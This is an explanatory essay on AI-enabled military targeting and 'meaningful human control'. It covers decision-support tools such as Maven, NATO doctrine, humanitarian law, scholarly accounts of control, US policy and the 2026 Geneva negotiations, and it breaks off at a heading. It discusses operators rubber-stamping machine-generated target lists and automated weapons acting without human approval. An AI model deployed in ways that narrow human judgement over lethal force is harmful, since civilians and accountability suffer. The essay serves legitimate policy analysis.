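# Meaningful human control and the human's final decision in AI-enabled targeting

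## How does AI enter the decision to attack?

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and check the results. It used to be slow staff work in which analysts studied photographs and intercepted messages, officers compiled lists, lawyers read them and a commander approved them. Decision-support systems, which are programs that process data to help someone decide, date back to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. Most military versions are still in development, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), but some are in the field. Geairon observes in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) that militaries now concentrate AI upstream of the use of force, in planning, targeting and the evaluation of effects.

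Armed forces that use AI in targeting tend to say that a person still makes the final decision. The US military, for example, maintains that commanders always make the final call, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Final engagement authority is the power to approve or refuse an attack before it happens. How much this authority matters depends on the information that reaches the person who holds it.

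### From a satellite image to a target list

Suppose a truck-mounted missile launcher stands beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes two ways it could come under attack. In deliberate targeting, staff study and list a target in advance. In dynamic targeting, the target turns up during the current operation (usually the current 24 hours) and has to pass the same kinds of check much faster. Because the launcher moves, this example follows dynamic targeting.

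AI can enter the decision to attack at the first step, finding a target. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how one US Army corps uses algorithms to scan satellite pictures for types of object such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Each detection appears on the whole staff's screens in real time. The case for AI is probably strongest at this step, because there is far more imagery than people can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. People still decide where to point the sensors and look at what the algorithm flags, but they don't have time to look at most of what it doesn't flag.

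Identification comes next. In the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, a yellow box appears around the possible launcher, and a human analyst accepts or rejects the label. NATO's standard is "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty about both the object's function and its location. Software can supply the coordinates and match the shape against other sensor data, but the analyst has to decide whether the object is a working launcher, a decoy or a crane lorry.

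People are harder to identify as targets than launchers because membership of an armed group has no visible shape. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes systems that propose an individual as a target when data on his daily behaviour correlate with data on other suspects. An analyst checking such a proposal can compare it only with more data of the same kind, not with a picture.

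The launcher now becomes a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack it. AI can assemble the file and rank the launcher against other candidates. Under NATO procedure, a person or a board then validates the nomination by confirming that the attack would serve the commander's aims and be lawful, and that the sources are credible. Staff also check the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and churches. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a warning from the US Joint Chiefs' manual that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

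### Three legal rules and the people they bind

Whether an attack is lawful depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The launcher is a military objective, but the warehouse is one only if the enemy puts it to military use.

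Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage can justify, so someone has to weigh the two for each attack, based on the circumstances at the time.

The duty to take precautions in attack requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the expected harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available.

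All three rules bind people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes this law, told the UN that people must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute, and that the duty to comply falls on them rather than the system they use. The planner and the pilot therefore share this duty with the commander who approves the attack. In another text, the ICRC says these people may take a program's output into account, but that technical indicators can never replace the judgement of whether a person or object may lawfully be attacked.

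Software can still help at this step, where staff produce a collateral damage estimate. This approximates the unintended casualties and destruction that a given weapon would cause at a given place and time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports on a tool from Palantir, the company behind Maven's software, that flags possible civilians near a target. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each detection before it enters the estimate. This is the vendor's description of its own product, not a test of it. Well-designed decision support may still reduce civilian harm, as the ICRC itself accepts.

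A model might predict that six people will be in the warehouse at noon, but it can't settle whether six is excessive. That depends on what destroying the launcher today is worth, and the law leaves that judgement to a person. NATO likewise says its estimates are meant to aid the commander's judgement, not replace it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises the concern that estimates will gradually replace that judgement anyway, as states come to treat probabilistic outputs as legal assessments.

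### Approval, strike and review

In the NATO sequence for dynamic targets (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess), final approval comes only in the fourth step, when staff have already satisfied the restrictions on the attack and are assigning a weapon. NATO calls the power to approve "target engagement authority". A commander who holds it may be able to delegate it to a lower level, depending on the type of target, the risk and the expected civilian harm.

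On a modern system, the approver sees a short list of options. Maven ranks the available aircraft or missiles, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, pick one, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same interface. CSIS quotes a Pentagon official who says this work formerly took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those handovers wasted time, but they presumably also gave people chances to raise doubts.

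During the strike, software can track the launcher while people watch for changes, such as a bus pulling up, because the duty to call off an attack continues after approval. Afterwards, AI can help assess the damage. People decide whether to strike again, and NATO doctrine calls for a mechanism to track civilian casualties. The results shape the next round of targeting, so recording a strike on the wrong target as a success may well make similar mistakes more likely.

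### Recommending a target and attacking one

Everything AI has done to the launcher so far is decision support: it finds, ranks or recommends, and it does not fire. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun draw the contrast through the path that an error takes. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher, it attacks the lorry unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Autonomous weapons also do their work in one phase, the execution of the mission, whereas decision support can appear in every phase from planning to review. (Autonomy doesn't strictly require AI, either. Some analysts count landmines.)

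A common shorthand classifies systems by the person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody can intervene.

A single system can switch between these arrangements. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the line between the two kinds of system depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements as much as on hardware.

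Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that once these systems identify, select and nominate targets, they can narrow or even exclude meaningful human involvement, though a person formally decides. They therefore dispute the systems' reputation for safety. Decision support sounds safer largely because it has a human in the loop by definition, but being "in the loop" refers only to the person's place in the process and doesn't establish what the person knows.

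Diplomats have mostly worked on the weapons that fire by themselves. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any single state can block a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, according to Le Poidevin's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026), and now do so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In November 2026 they gave the group two years to develop an international instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

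### What the approver did not choose

The commander with the launcher on the screen can approve or reject the attack. But other people, some of them months earlier and in another country, have already made a series of choices that determine what she is deciding on.

The algorithm looks for launchers because its developers trained it on launchers. Blanchard and Bruun point out that people can decide on target types as early as design and development. If the training set contained no crane lorries, the algorithm may well mistake one for a launcher.

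Somebody also chose the threshold, the level of confidence at which a detection appears on the screen. Suppose the satellite images show 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. With a lenient threshold, the algorithm catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, or about 100 vehicles. The staff see 119 boxes, of which roughly one in six is real. With a strict threshold, it catches 14 and wrongly flags 0.1%, or about 10. The staff now see 24 boxes, more than half of them real, but six launchers go unflagged. A careful reviewer would treat a box from the first setting very differently from a box from the second, but the two may look the same on the screen.

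How much doubt is tolerable is partly a legal question, and allies disagree about it. Under NATO doctrine, if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as the warehouse, is contributing to military action, it is presumed not to be. The United States entered a formal reservation, stating that customary law contains no such presumption. An engineer who sets a threshold for flagging warehouses takes a side in this disagreement, perhaps unknowingly.

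Earlier choices also determine the data. Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and a commander cannot inspect them all. If the latest record of who uses the warehouse is a month old, so is the civilian estimate, however precise it looks.

For urgent targets, NATO headquarters issue a matrix in advance that lists authorised levels of collateral damage. If the estimate for the warehouse falls below the authorised level, the strike reaches the commander as one within limits. Under the doctrine, she must still decide for herself whether the civilian harm would be excessive, but a busy commander might assume that a strike within limits has already passed that test.

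The person who decides whether to attack may be very busy. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites reports that in the US-Israeli war against Iran, information that used to take hours or days reached senior commanders in minutes. GZERO Media, drawing on the reporter Katrina Manson, says Maven could handle around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 after. A rate of 5,000 a day is one target every 17 seconds around the clock, though the time available to check each target depends on how many people share the work.

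CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. Its evidence is an exercise series in which roughly 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. That comparison doesn't measure how often the 20 were wrong. Manson describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. He is only one man, and he was accepting potential targets, not ordering strikes, but the targets he accepts go on to someone else for approval.

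Strictly speaking, he and the commander are both in the loop, and the commander keeps final engagement authority throughout. People who demand "meaningful human control" over the use of force want more than this, which raises the question of what makes the final approval a real decision.

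## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in a criticism of a British government promise. In March 2013, a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always operate under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British NGO that works to limit the harm weapons do, compared this promise with a doctrine note from his own ministry two years earlier. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that tells a supervisor about possible targets to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be lawful as long as the controlling system assessed the legal principles appropriately.

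The promise and the note don't strictly contradict each other. Someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, even if only where to fly and what to look for, so in a thin sense every weapon is under human control. Article 36 wanted a thicker sense and asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three conditions:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects there, and why anyone or anything has suggested a specific object as a target.
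- Action: a person does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

One attack may include several target objects. But on this account, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

In November 2013, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. Later writers keep returning to this example. The person is in the loop, and nothing fires without him, but he has almost no control over the attack.

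The same paper discusses a harder example, a weapon already in service that picks its own target. An artillery crew fires a sensor-fused shell over a chosen patch of ground. The shell searches for a signal such as the heat of a vehicle engine and strikes the first object that matches. Heat is only a proxy for "enemy armour", since a tractor or a school bus has a warm engine too. The commander's control comes from the target profile and the location, size and duration of the search. If the search is short and its area is small and fixed, Article 36 expects her to know what else the shell might hit.

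### Adding conditions

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes turned these ideas into a framework for the delegates in Geneva. (Moyes ran Article 36; Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State.) They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, isn't in control in any substantive sense. These premises leave open what control does require, so they propose four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard.

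Compared with 2013, they add the qualities of the machine and the chance for "timely" intervention after the attack has begun. The second addition is looser than it sounds, because "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days and the intervention may come from another system rather than a person.

Control in this framework covers design and training before a war, attacks during it, and accountability afterwards. But Roff and Moyes insist that none of this replaces control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement. Approving a campaign doesn't give a general control over each attack in it. They worry that the law doesn't specify how large "an attack" can be. Suppose a commander orders a swarm to destroy every launcher in a province over the next month, and everyone agrees to call this one attack. She could then weigh civilian harm against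 military advantage only once, at the start, for several hundred strikes. Requiring meaningful control over each attack is meant to prevent "an attack" from being defined that broadly.

Article 36 (2016), a companion paper by Moyes, explains that predictability depends on both the weapon and its surroundings, so a well-tested weapon can be unpredictable in a busy town. The paper adds that when surroundings are equally complex, a larger area or a longer search always means less control, because people move in and out or the commander's aims change. A large stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small stretch of land. How much control is enough remains open, and Roff and Moyes say that drawing this line is a political choice.

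### Starting from weapons that nobody objects to

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, examine how people control the weapons they already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide and knows only what sensors and computers show him. At the time, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets or missiles automatically under human supervision. Horowitz and Scharre argue that if a definition of meaningful human control excludes these cases, it does little to identify what is new in autonomous weapons.

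They mainly criticize a standard proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. It would require "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means to abort the attack quickly. Commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the time of the catapult, and they have never been able to stop a projectile such as a rock after launching it.

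Horowitz and Scharre propose three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon's design and testing, and its operators' training, make control over it effective. Not everyone in the chain needs all the information. A pilot who bombs a fixed target from a prepared list can rely on the staff who chose the target, but must not trust them blindly.

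The weakness of this method is that a standard based on existing practice can hardly be used to show that an existing practice is defective, and some uses of AI in targeting are now existing practice. Horowitz and Scharre were also describing control more than recommending a rule. CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank that published their paper, told the Geneva meeting that its analysis didn't settle whether states should adopt the concept.

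The purpose of meaningful human control is also unsettled. On one view, it is only a way to ensure that people can use weapons in line with existing law. On a more demanding view, it is an additional rule, so a weapon that satisfied distinction and proportionality without it would still be illegal. The possible reasons for this extra rule are that somebody should be accountable when the weapon fails, that killing calls for a moral agent's judgement, and that a weapon that usually works lawfully might do enormous damage when it malfunctions.

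### Tracking and tracing

A list of conditions doesn't explain why meeting them amounts to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look for an explanation in the debate about free will. They draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when it comes from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. If an agoraphobic man sees someone in trouble on the street and knows he ought to help but can't go outside, his mechanism doesn't respond to reasons in the way the theory requires. A brainwashed man isn't responsible because the mechanism he acts from isn't his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond the brain to include the software, interfaces and staff through which a commander acts.

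The first part becomes their tracking condition. A system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the effect. To make "responds" precise, they use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would happen if the facts were different. Let *P* be "there are children at the target". A method for finding out tracks *P* if both of these hold:

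- If *P* were true, the method would report children.
- If *P* were false, the method would not report children.

Both conditions cover situations that may never arise, so a good record so far doesn't establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It had learned to detect snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A launcher detector trained only on pictures from desert bases could have the same defect, and testing it on more desert pictures wouldn't reveal it.

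Tracking requires a system to act on the relevant reasons as well as get the facts right. If children at the target are a reason to call off the strike, their presence has to change what the system does. The paper's military example is a British naval gun that classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly during the Falklands war because allies used that type, although Argentina had fired it. A gun that sorts missiles by make isn't tracking what its captain cares about, which is who fired them. The history is doubtful, since the gun named in the paper, Goalkeeper, seems to have entered British service only after that war.

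The reasons can belong to the operator, designers, legislators or anyone else relevant along the chain, and they can be bad reasons. If a commander deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage, and it does what she wanted, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the attack as under meaningful human control. She is culpable because control in their sense makes an attack attributable to someone without making it right.

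The second part, ownership, becomes the tracing condition. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to the decision to drink when he knew he would drive. With machines, responsibility traces back to several people. An airline pilot should check that her collision-avoidance system will let her do what she ought to do, but she can't check all of it and has to rely on engineers and inspectors, so responsibility for a failure may trace back to them. The condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold those effects against them.

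Tracing requires the same person to both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts the responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimates the weapon. Each meets only half of the requirement, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody has been malicious or, perhaps, even careless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

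Having a person in the loop isn't enough for control. She may be able to stop the weapon but not influence a more important part of the process, such as how the software chose the target. She may lack information or options, or she may have both and still be unable to respond well because she misjudges the machine or can't cope with the situation.

It also follows, more controversially, that a person in the loop isn't necessary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a dispute on this point between Peter Asaro and Mark Roorda. Asaro holds that an operator has to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda replies that nobody need be involved at the moment of engagement if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's, because they will then release the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they release it anywhere else, they are to blame. Santoni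 de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but not that existing procedures guarantee it. A commander would have to assess, among other things, the weapon's range and explosive power, its software's resistance to tampering, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place and the training of its crew. She may not know all this even if it is her official duty to. In 2018, the two also thought that robots which started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings would fail the tracking condition.

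One weakness of the account, which its proponents partly concede, is that someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. A generous choice of reasons could make a badly controlled weapon look well controlled. In targeting, though, the law limits this choice somewhat, because the relevant reasons must include distinction, proportionality and precautions.

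### The Pentagon's judgment and the Red Cross's effects

The United States prefers different wording. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording dates from the directive's first version in 2012. "Judgment" is more permissive than "control", because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to deploy a weapon and then have no control over it. Most of the content is in the supporting requirements, which include realistic testing, training, doctrine and tactics. When the current version came out, an official told Breaking Defense that it doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

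"Appropriate" has never had a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill it describes would give the term some content: human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, manual fail-safes, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. These records would be a real change because investigators could see why a system had picked a target.

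A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, before the early September deadline. It adds that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them. Revising the policy could therefore change how much control people have over these weapons without any change to the hardware.

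The ICRC's approach focuses on a weapon's effects on the people and things around it. In its May 2021 position paper, the ICRC asks states to adopt new binding rules, including bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* calls the position paper ground-breaking. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It also wants to restrict their use to situations such as those without civilians present, and to require supervision that allows a person to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Roughly, a commander has control over effects if she can foresee what the weapon will do and has limited it to what she could lawfully intend, and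 it matters less whether she picked the individual target.

### Three test cases

In the first case, an operator approves each target on a machine-generated list without seeing the evidence for it. In the second, a commander sends a loitering munition into an area that she knows holds no civilians, and nobody approves the individual strike. A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives onto it. In the third, a ship's crew switches its air-defence gun to automatic mode. The gun then fires at incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches and can turn it off.

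None of the six accounts comes with a ruling on all three cases, so the verdicts below are inferences from their conditions.

| Account | Approving an unseen list | Munition, no civilians | Gun on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Not control: he doesn't know why each target is there | Control, if area and time are tight enough for one attack | Unsettled: depends on how much one activation covers |
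| Roff and Moyes | Not control | Control, within the same limits | Control, if someone or something can step in in time |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Not control, unless another person checked the evidence | Control, with testing and training | Control |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | His approval adds no control | Control, if the commander understands the weapon | Control, if the gun tracks hostility |
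| U.S. Department of Defense | Directive probably doesn't apply | Probably acceptable | Probably acceptable |
| ICRC | Breaches the duty to judge each attack | Acceptable only against objects | Acceptable within limits |

Tracking best explains what is wrong with the first case. Suppose the third name on the list belongs to a baker whose phone happened to travel with a militant's. The operator's screen would look the same if the man were a militant, so the operator's approval doesn't depend on whether he is one, which is the fact that should decide it. The attack might still be under someone's control, if the software tracks the right things and some other person understands it and answers for it, but the operator adds only a delay. The army targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" was in much the same position, one step earlier in the process.

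The American formula, the country's best-known standard for human judgment, largely misses this case. The directive covers weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to software that writes a list. The software doesn't fire anything, and the missile that follows may be an ordinary one that a person aims. Other American rules, including the law of war, still apply to the strike.

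The loitering munition does well because the commander has already checked that there are no civilians in the area, so it doesn't need to tell them from fighters. Similarly, in an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a self-driving car that can't handle cyclists may be fine on a road without any. But the commander's check goes out of date as people move. If she has also checked a belt 2 km wide around the area, someone outside the belt needs 24 minutes to reach the area on foot at 5 km/h, or two minutes by car at 60 km/h. A ten-minute search is therefore too short for anyone to arrive on foot, but a car could. Either could arrive during a two-hour search, so it is safe only if somebody keeps watching and can call the munition off.

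An area without civilians may still contain soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the law protects them too. This problem will rarely arise with a munition that targets radars, but it will with one that targets people, which is the kind the ICRC would ban outright. The other accounts include no such ban, but it's hard to see how a munition that can't recognise a surrender could meet the tracking condition.

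The gun is the hardest case for anyone who wants a human decision before every shot. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second covers its last 3 km in ten seconds. If the crew had to approve each engagement in that time, they would just be pressing a button when a light came on, which would make the third case much like the first. Any control they have comes earlier, from knowing how the gun behaves and deciding when to switch it on. Horowitz and Scharre find this sufficient. Article 36 is warier. It acknowledges that people defend such guns as lawful on these grounds, but asks what limits on target and setting would guarantee meaningful control, because without an answer the same defence could justify ever wider uses. A gun left on automatic for ten minutes in open sea during a missile attack is very different from one left on for a week beside an airline route.

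In the usual shorthand, the operator with the list is in the loop, the gun's crew is on the loop, and the munition's commander is out of the loop once she has launched it. These labels don't measure control, since the operator has the least of the three on nearly every account of meaningful human control that applies to him.

### Is the phrase too vague?

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out in 2016 that meaningful human control had wide support, but that its supporters had not agreed on what it requires. Horowitz and Scharre had already warned that an undefined phrase might be only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase, or might seem to resolve problems that it leaves untouched. There isn't even agreement on what people should control. *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people who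 use the phrase may mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over individual attacks. A person can easily have one of these kinds of control without another. For example, a commander who launches a munition that selects its own target has no control over that selection after launch, but arguably has control over the attack.

Article 36 replies that the critics focus too much on the adjective. It argues that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until someone said what it consists of, and that "meaningful" was meant to start that work. The Geneva talks partly support this, since the drafts there have moved to other wording and the dispute about content has continued. The law of war also contains imprecise terms that commanders still apply, such as "excessive" harm.

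To make "meaningful human control" more precise, Cook proposes in *Taming Killer Robots* to test weapons by time, geography and discernment. Crootof sees advantages in some imprecision because it lets states agree on a standard for technology that nobody can foresee, but she wants existing humanitarian law to set a minimum that any interpretation must meet.

These replies work better for some cases than for others. The accounts above differ on the gun, and a state could exploit that disagreement. But they hardly differ on the man with the list, and we can see that he falls below the threshold without knowing exactly where it is. The serious danger is that a government endorses the phrase, never says what it includes, and then cites the man with the list as proof that it complies. A government could still do this, since as late as 2025 *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*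 described the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

### Does it ignore how militaries decide?

Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, objects that people in this debate wrongly look for control in one person using one weapon at the moment of attack. Armed forces spread the decision over planners, analysts, lawyers, commanders and pilots. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it and may see only its coordinates. A definition of meaningful control that requires one person to know everything would therefore imply that conventional air forces have lacked it for decades.

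Horowitz and Scharre raise a similar difficulty using the example of a squad that enters a building. Control might lie with the senior commander who sets the rules of engagement, the local commander who orders the raid or the soldier who fires, and each of their decisions matters.

The better accounts can accommodate much of this. Roff and Moyes expect different people to act at different points, from maintaining the weapon to gathering intelligence, and under tracing, the person who understands the system need not be the person who fires. But the understanding must still exist somewhere, and Article 36 requires that knowledge of the aim, the weapon and the surroundings come together at some point where a person can make an informed judgement. In the pilot's case, the staff who assembled and approved the target bring this knowledge together, so his own ignorance is tolerable.

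Ekelhof's point still changes how an inspector should check whether people control an attack. The inspector should go back through the chain to find out who examined the evidence and whether that person could have said no, because watching the last person press the button would reveal little. There is usually an answer for an ordinary target file, but there may not be one for a list generated by a machine. The engineers can easily assume that an analyst will examine each entry, while the analyst assumes that the engineers have validated the system, and the commander assumes both.

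## What have states agreed in Geneva, and does it cover AI that only recommends targets?

On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The report sets out elements of a possible instrument, including a requirement of "control and human judgment" over these weapons. The elements don't bind anyone yet, and they almost certainly don't cover software that only recommends targets. A government could therefore support all of them and still have someone approve a list of targets without seeing the evidence.

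### From "responsibility" to "judgement and control"

The Group has never adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". Its eleven guiding principles of 2019 instead require states to retain human responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. Under the same principles, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that weapons comply with the law. In its report that year, the Group added that people must make certain judgements in good faith, based on the information available at the time. A state can accept all of this without agreeing that a person has to control the weapon.

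In 2023 the Group reached more practical conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*: states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators adequately. But it asked for such measures only "where necessary", as India reminded the other delegations in 2026.

Later in 2023, the parties to the CCW gave the Group three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it could become a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. The Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, produced a first draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. The draft became known as the rolling text.

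In the version of 18 December 2025, published as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the main sentence on the human role begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". The purpose is to keep the use and effects of LAWS within international law. States "should" ensure this through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
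- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously, so that its users can anticipate and control its effects;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself;
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects.

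Sweden later recalled that this phrase was already a compromise for the many states that had wanted "meaningful human control". The December version also moved the phrase. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports the Chair's explanation that it belonged in the part of the text on obligations specific to LAWS, rather than the part restating existing humanitarian law. The move looks editorial, but it also fits the view that existing law doesn't contain a separate duty of human control, which became a main point of dispute in the final week.

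### The dispute of 1 September 2026

The Group's last session began on 31 August. The Chair had proposed reversing the phrase, from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", and delegations spent much of the following day on it. The UN publishes transcripts of these meetings as United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Speech-recognition software produces them and they aren't official records, so small words in them may be wrong. (In one place, the software turned the disputed phrase into "controlling human judgment".)

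In the old order, "human" can apply to both nouns, so a reader will probably take the control to be human too. In the new order, "human" applies only to judgment, and the control could come from a machine. Suppose a loitering munition has a timer that shuts it down after 20 minutes. Both sides would presumably agree that the timer is useful and that a person should decide how long it runs. They disagree about whether the timer counts as the control the text requires.

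The United States delegate argued that automated measures of control have been part of weapons for decades, and that they put into effect what people have judged the law to require. He added that the Group had never agreed on the term "human control". Israel objected to the old phrase because people could easily read it as continuous human control over the weapon's operation. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, the United Kingdom said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need.

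Portugal replied that putting control before judgement could allow control without a human in the loop. Peru was willing to accept the new order, but not wording that would let the system exercise control. Egypt made the most careful case against the change, arguing that judgement decides whether an attack is lawful and control carries out that decision, so putting control first risks making judgement an afterthought. A state might then call a system compliant because of its technical controls alone.

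The Chair offered the reversal as part of a package. A second sentence would say that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use will comply with humanitarian law. This partly answers Portugal because it says that people exercise the control. The United States had legal concerns about the condition. It accepted that people must make certain judgements in good faith, but said that existing law doesn't require a specific determination of compliance and that one isn't always possible in practice.

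#### Is human control a legal standard?

The argument about grammar reflected a disagreement about law. The United States regards control and human judgment as part of complying with humanitarian law, but says they are not, and should not be, legal rules or standards. Türkiye's reasoning was that a rule of customary law needs consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law requires it, and that neither was developed enough to support a separate requirement of human control.

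The ICRC told the Group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It doesn't claim that this is a separate rule either, but derives it from existing rules, under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

Both positions start from distinction, proportionality and precautions, so they are closer than they sound. On the American view, though, a critic would have to show that a commander broke one of those rules, and a lack of control would at most be evidence of that. On the ICRC's view, a commander who uses a weapon whose effects she can't limit has already broken the rules, even if the weapon happens to hit only soldiers.

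#### How long does one judgement last?

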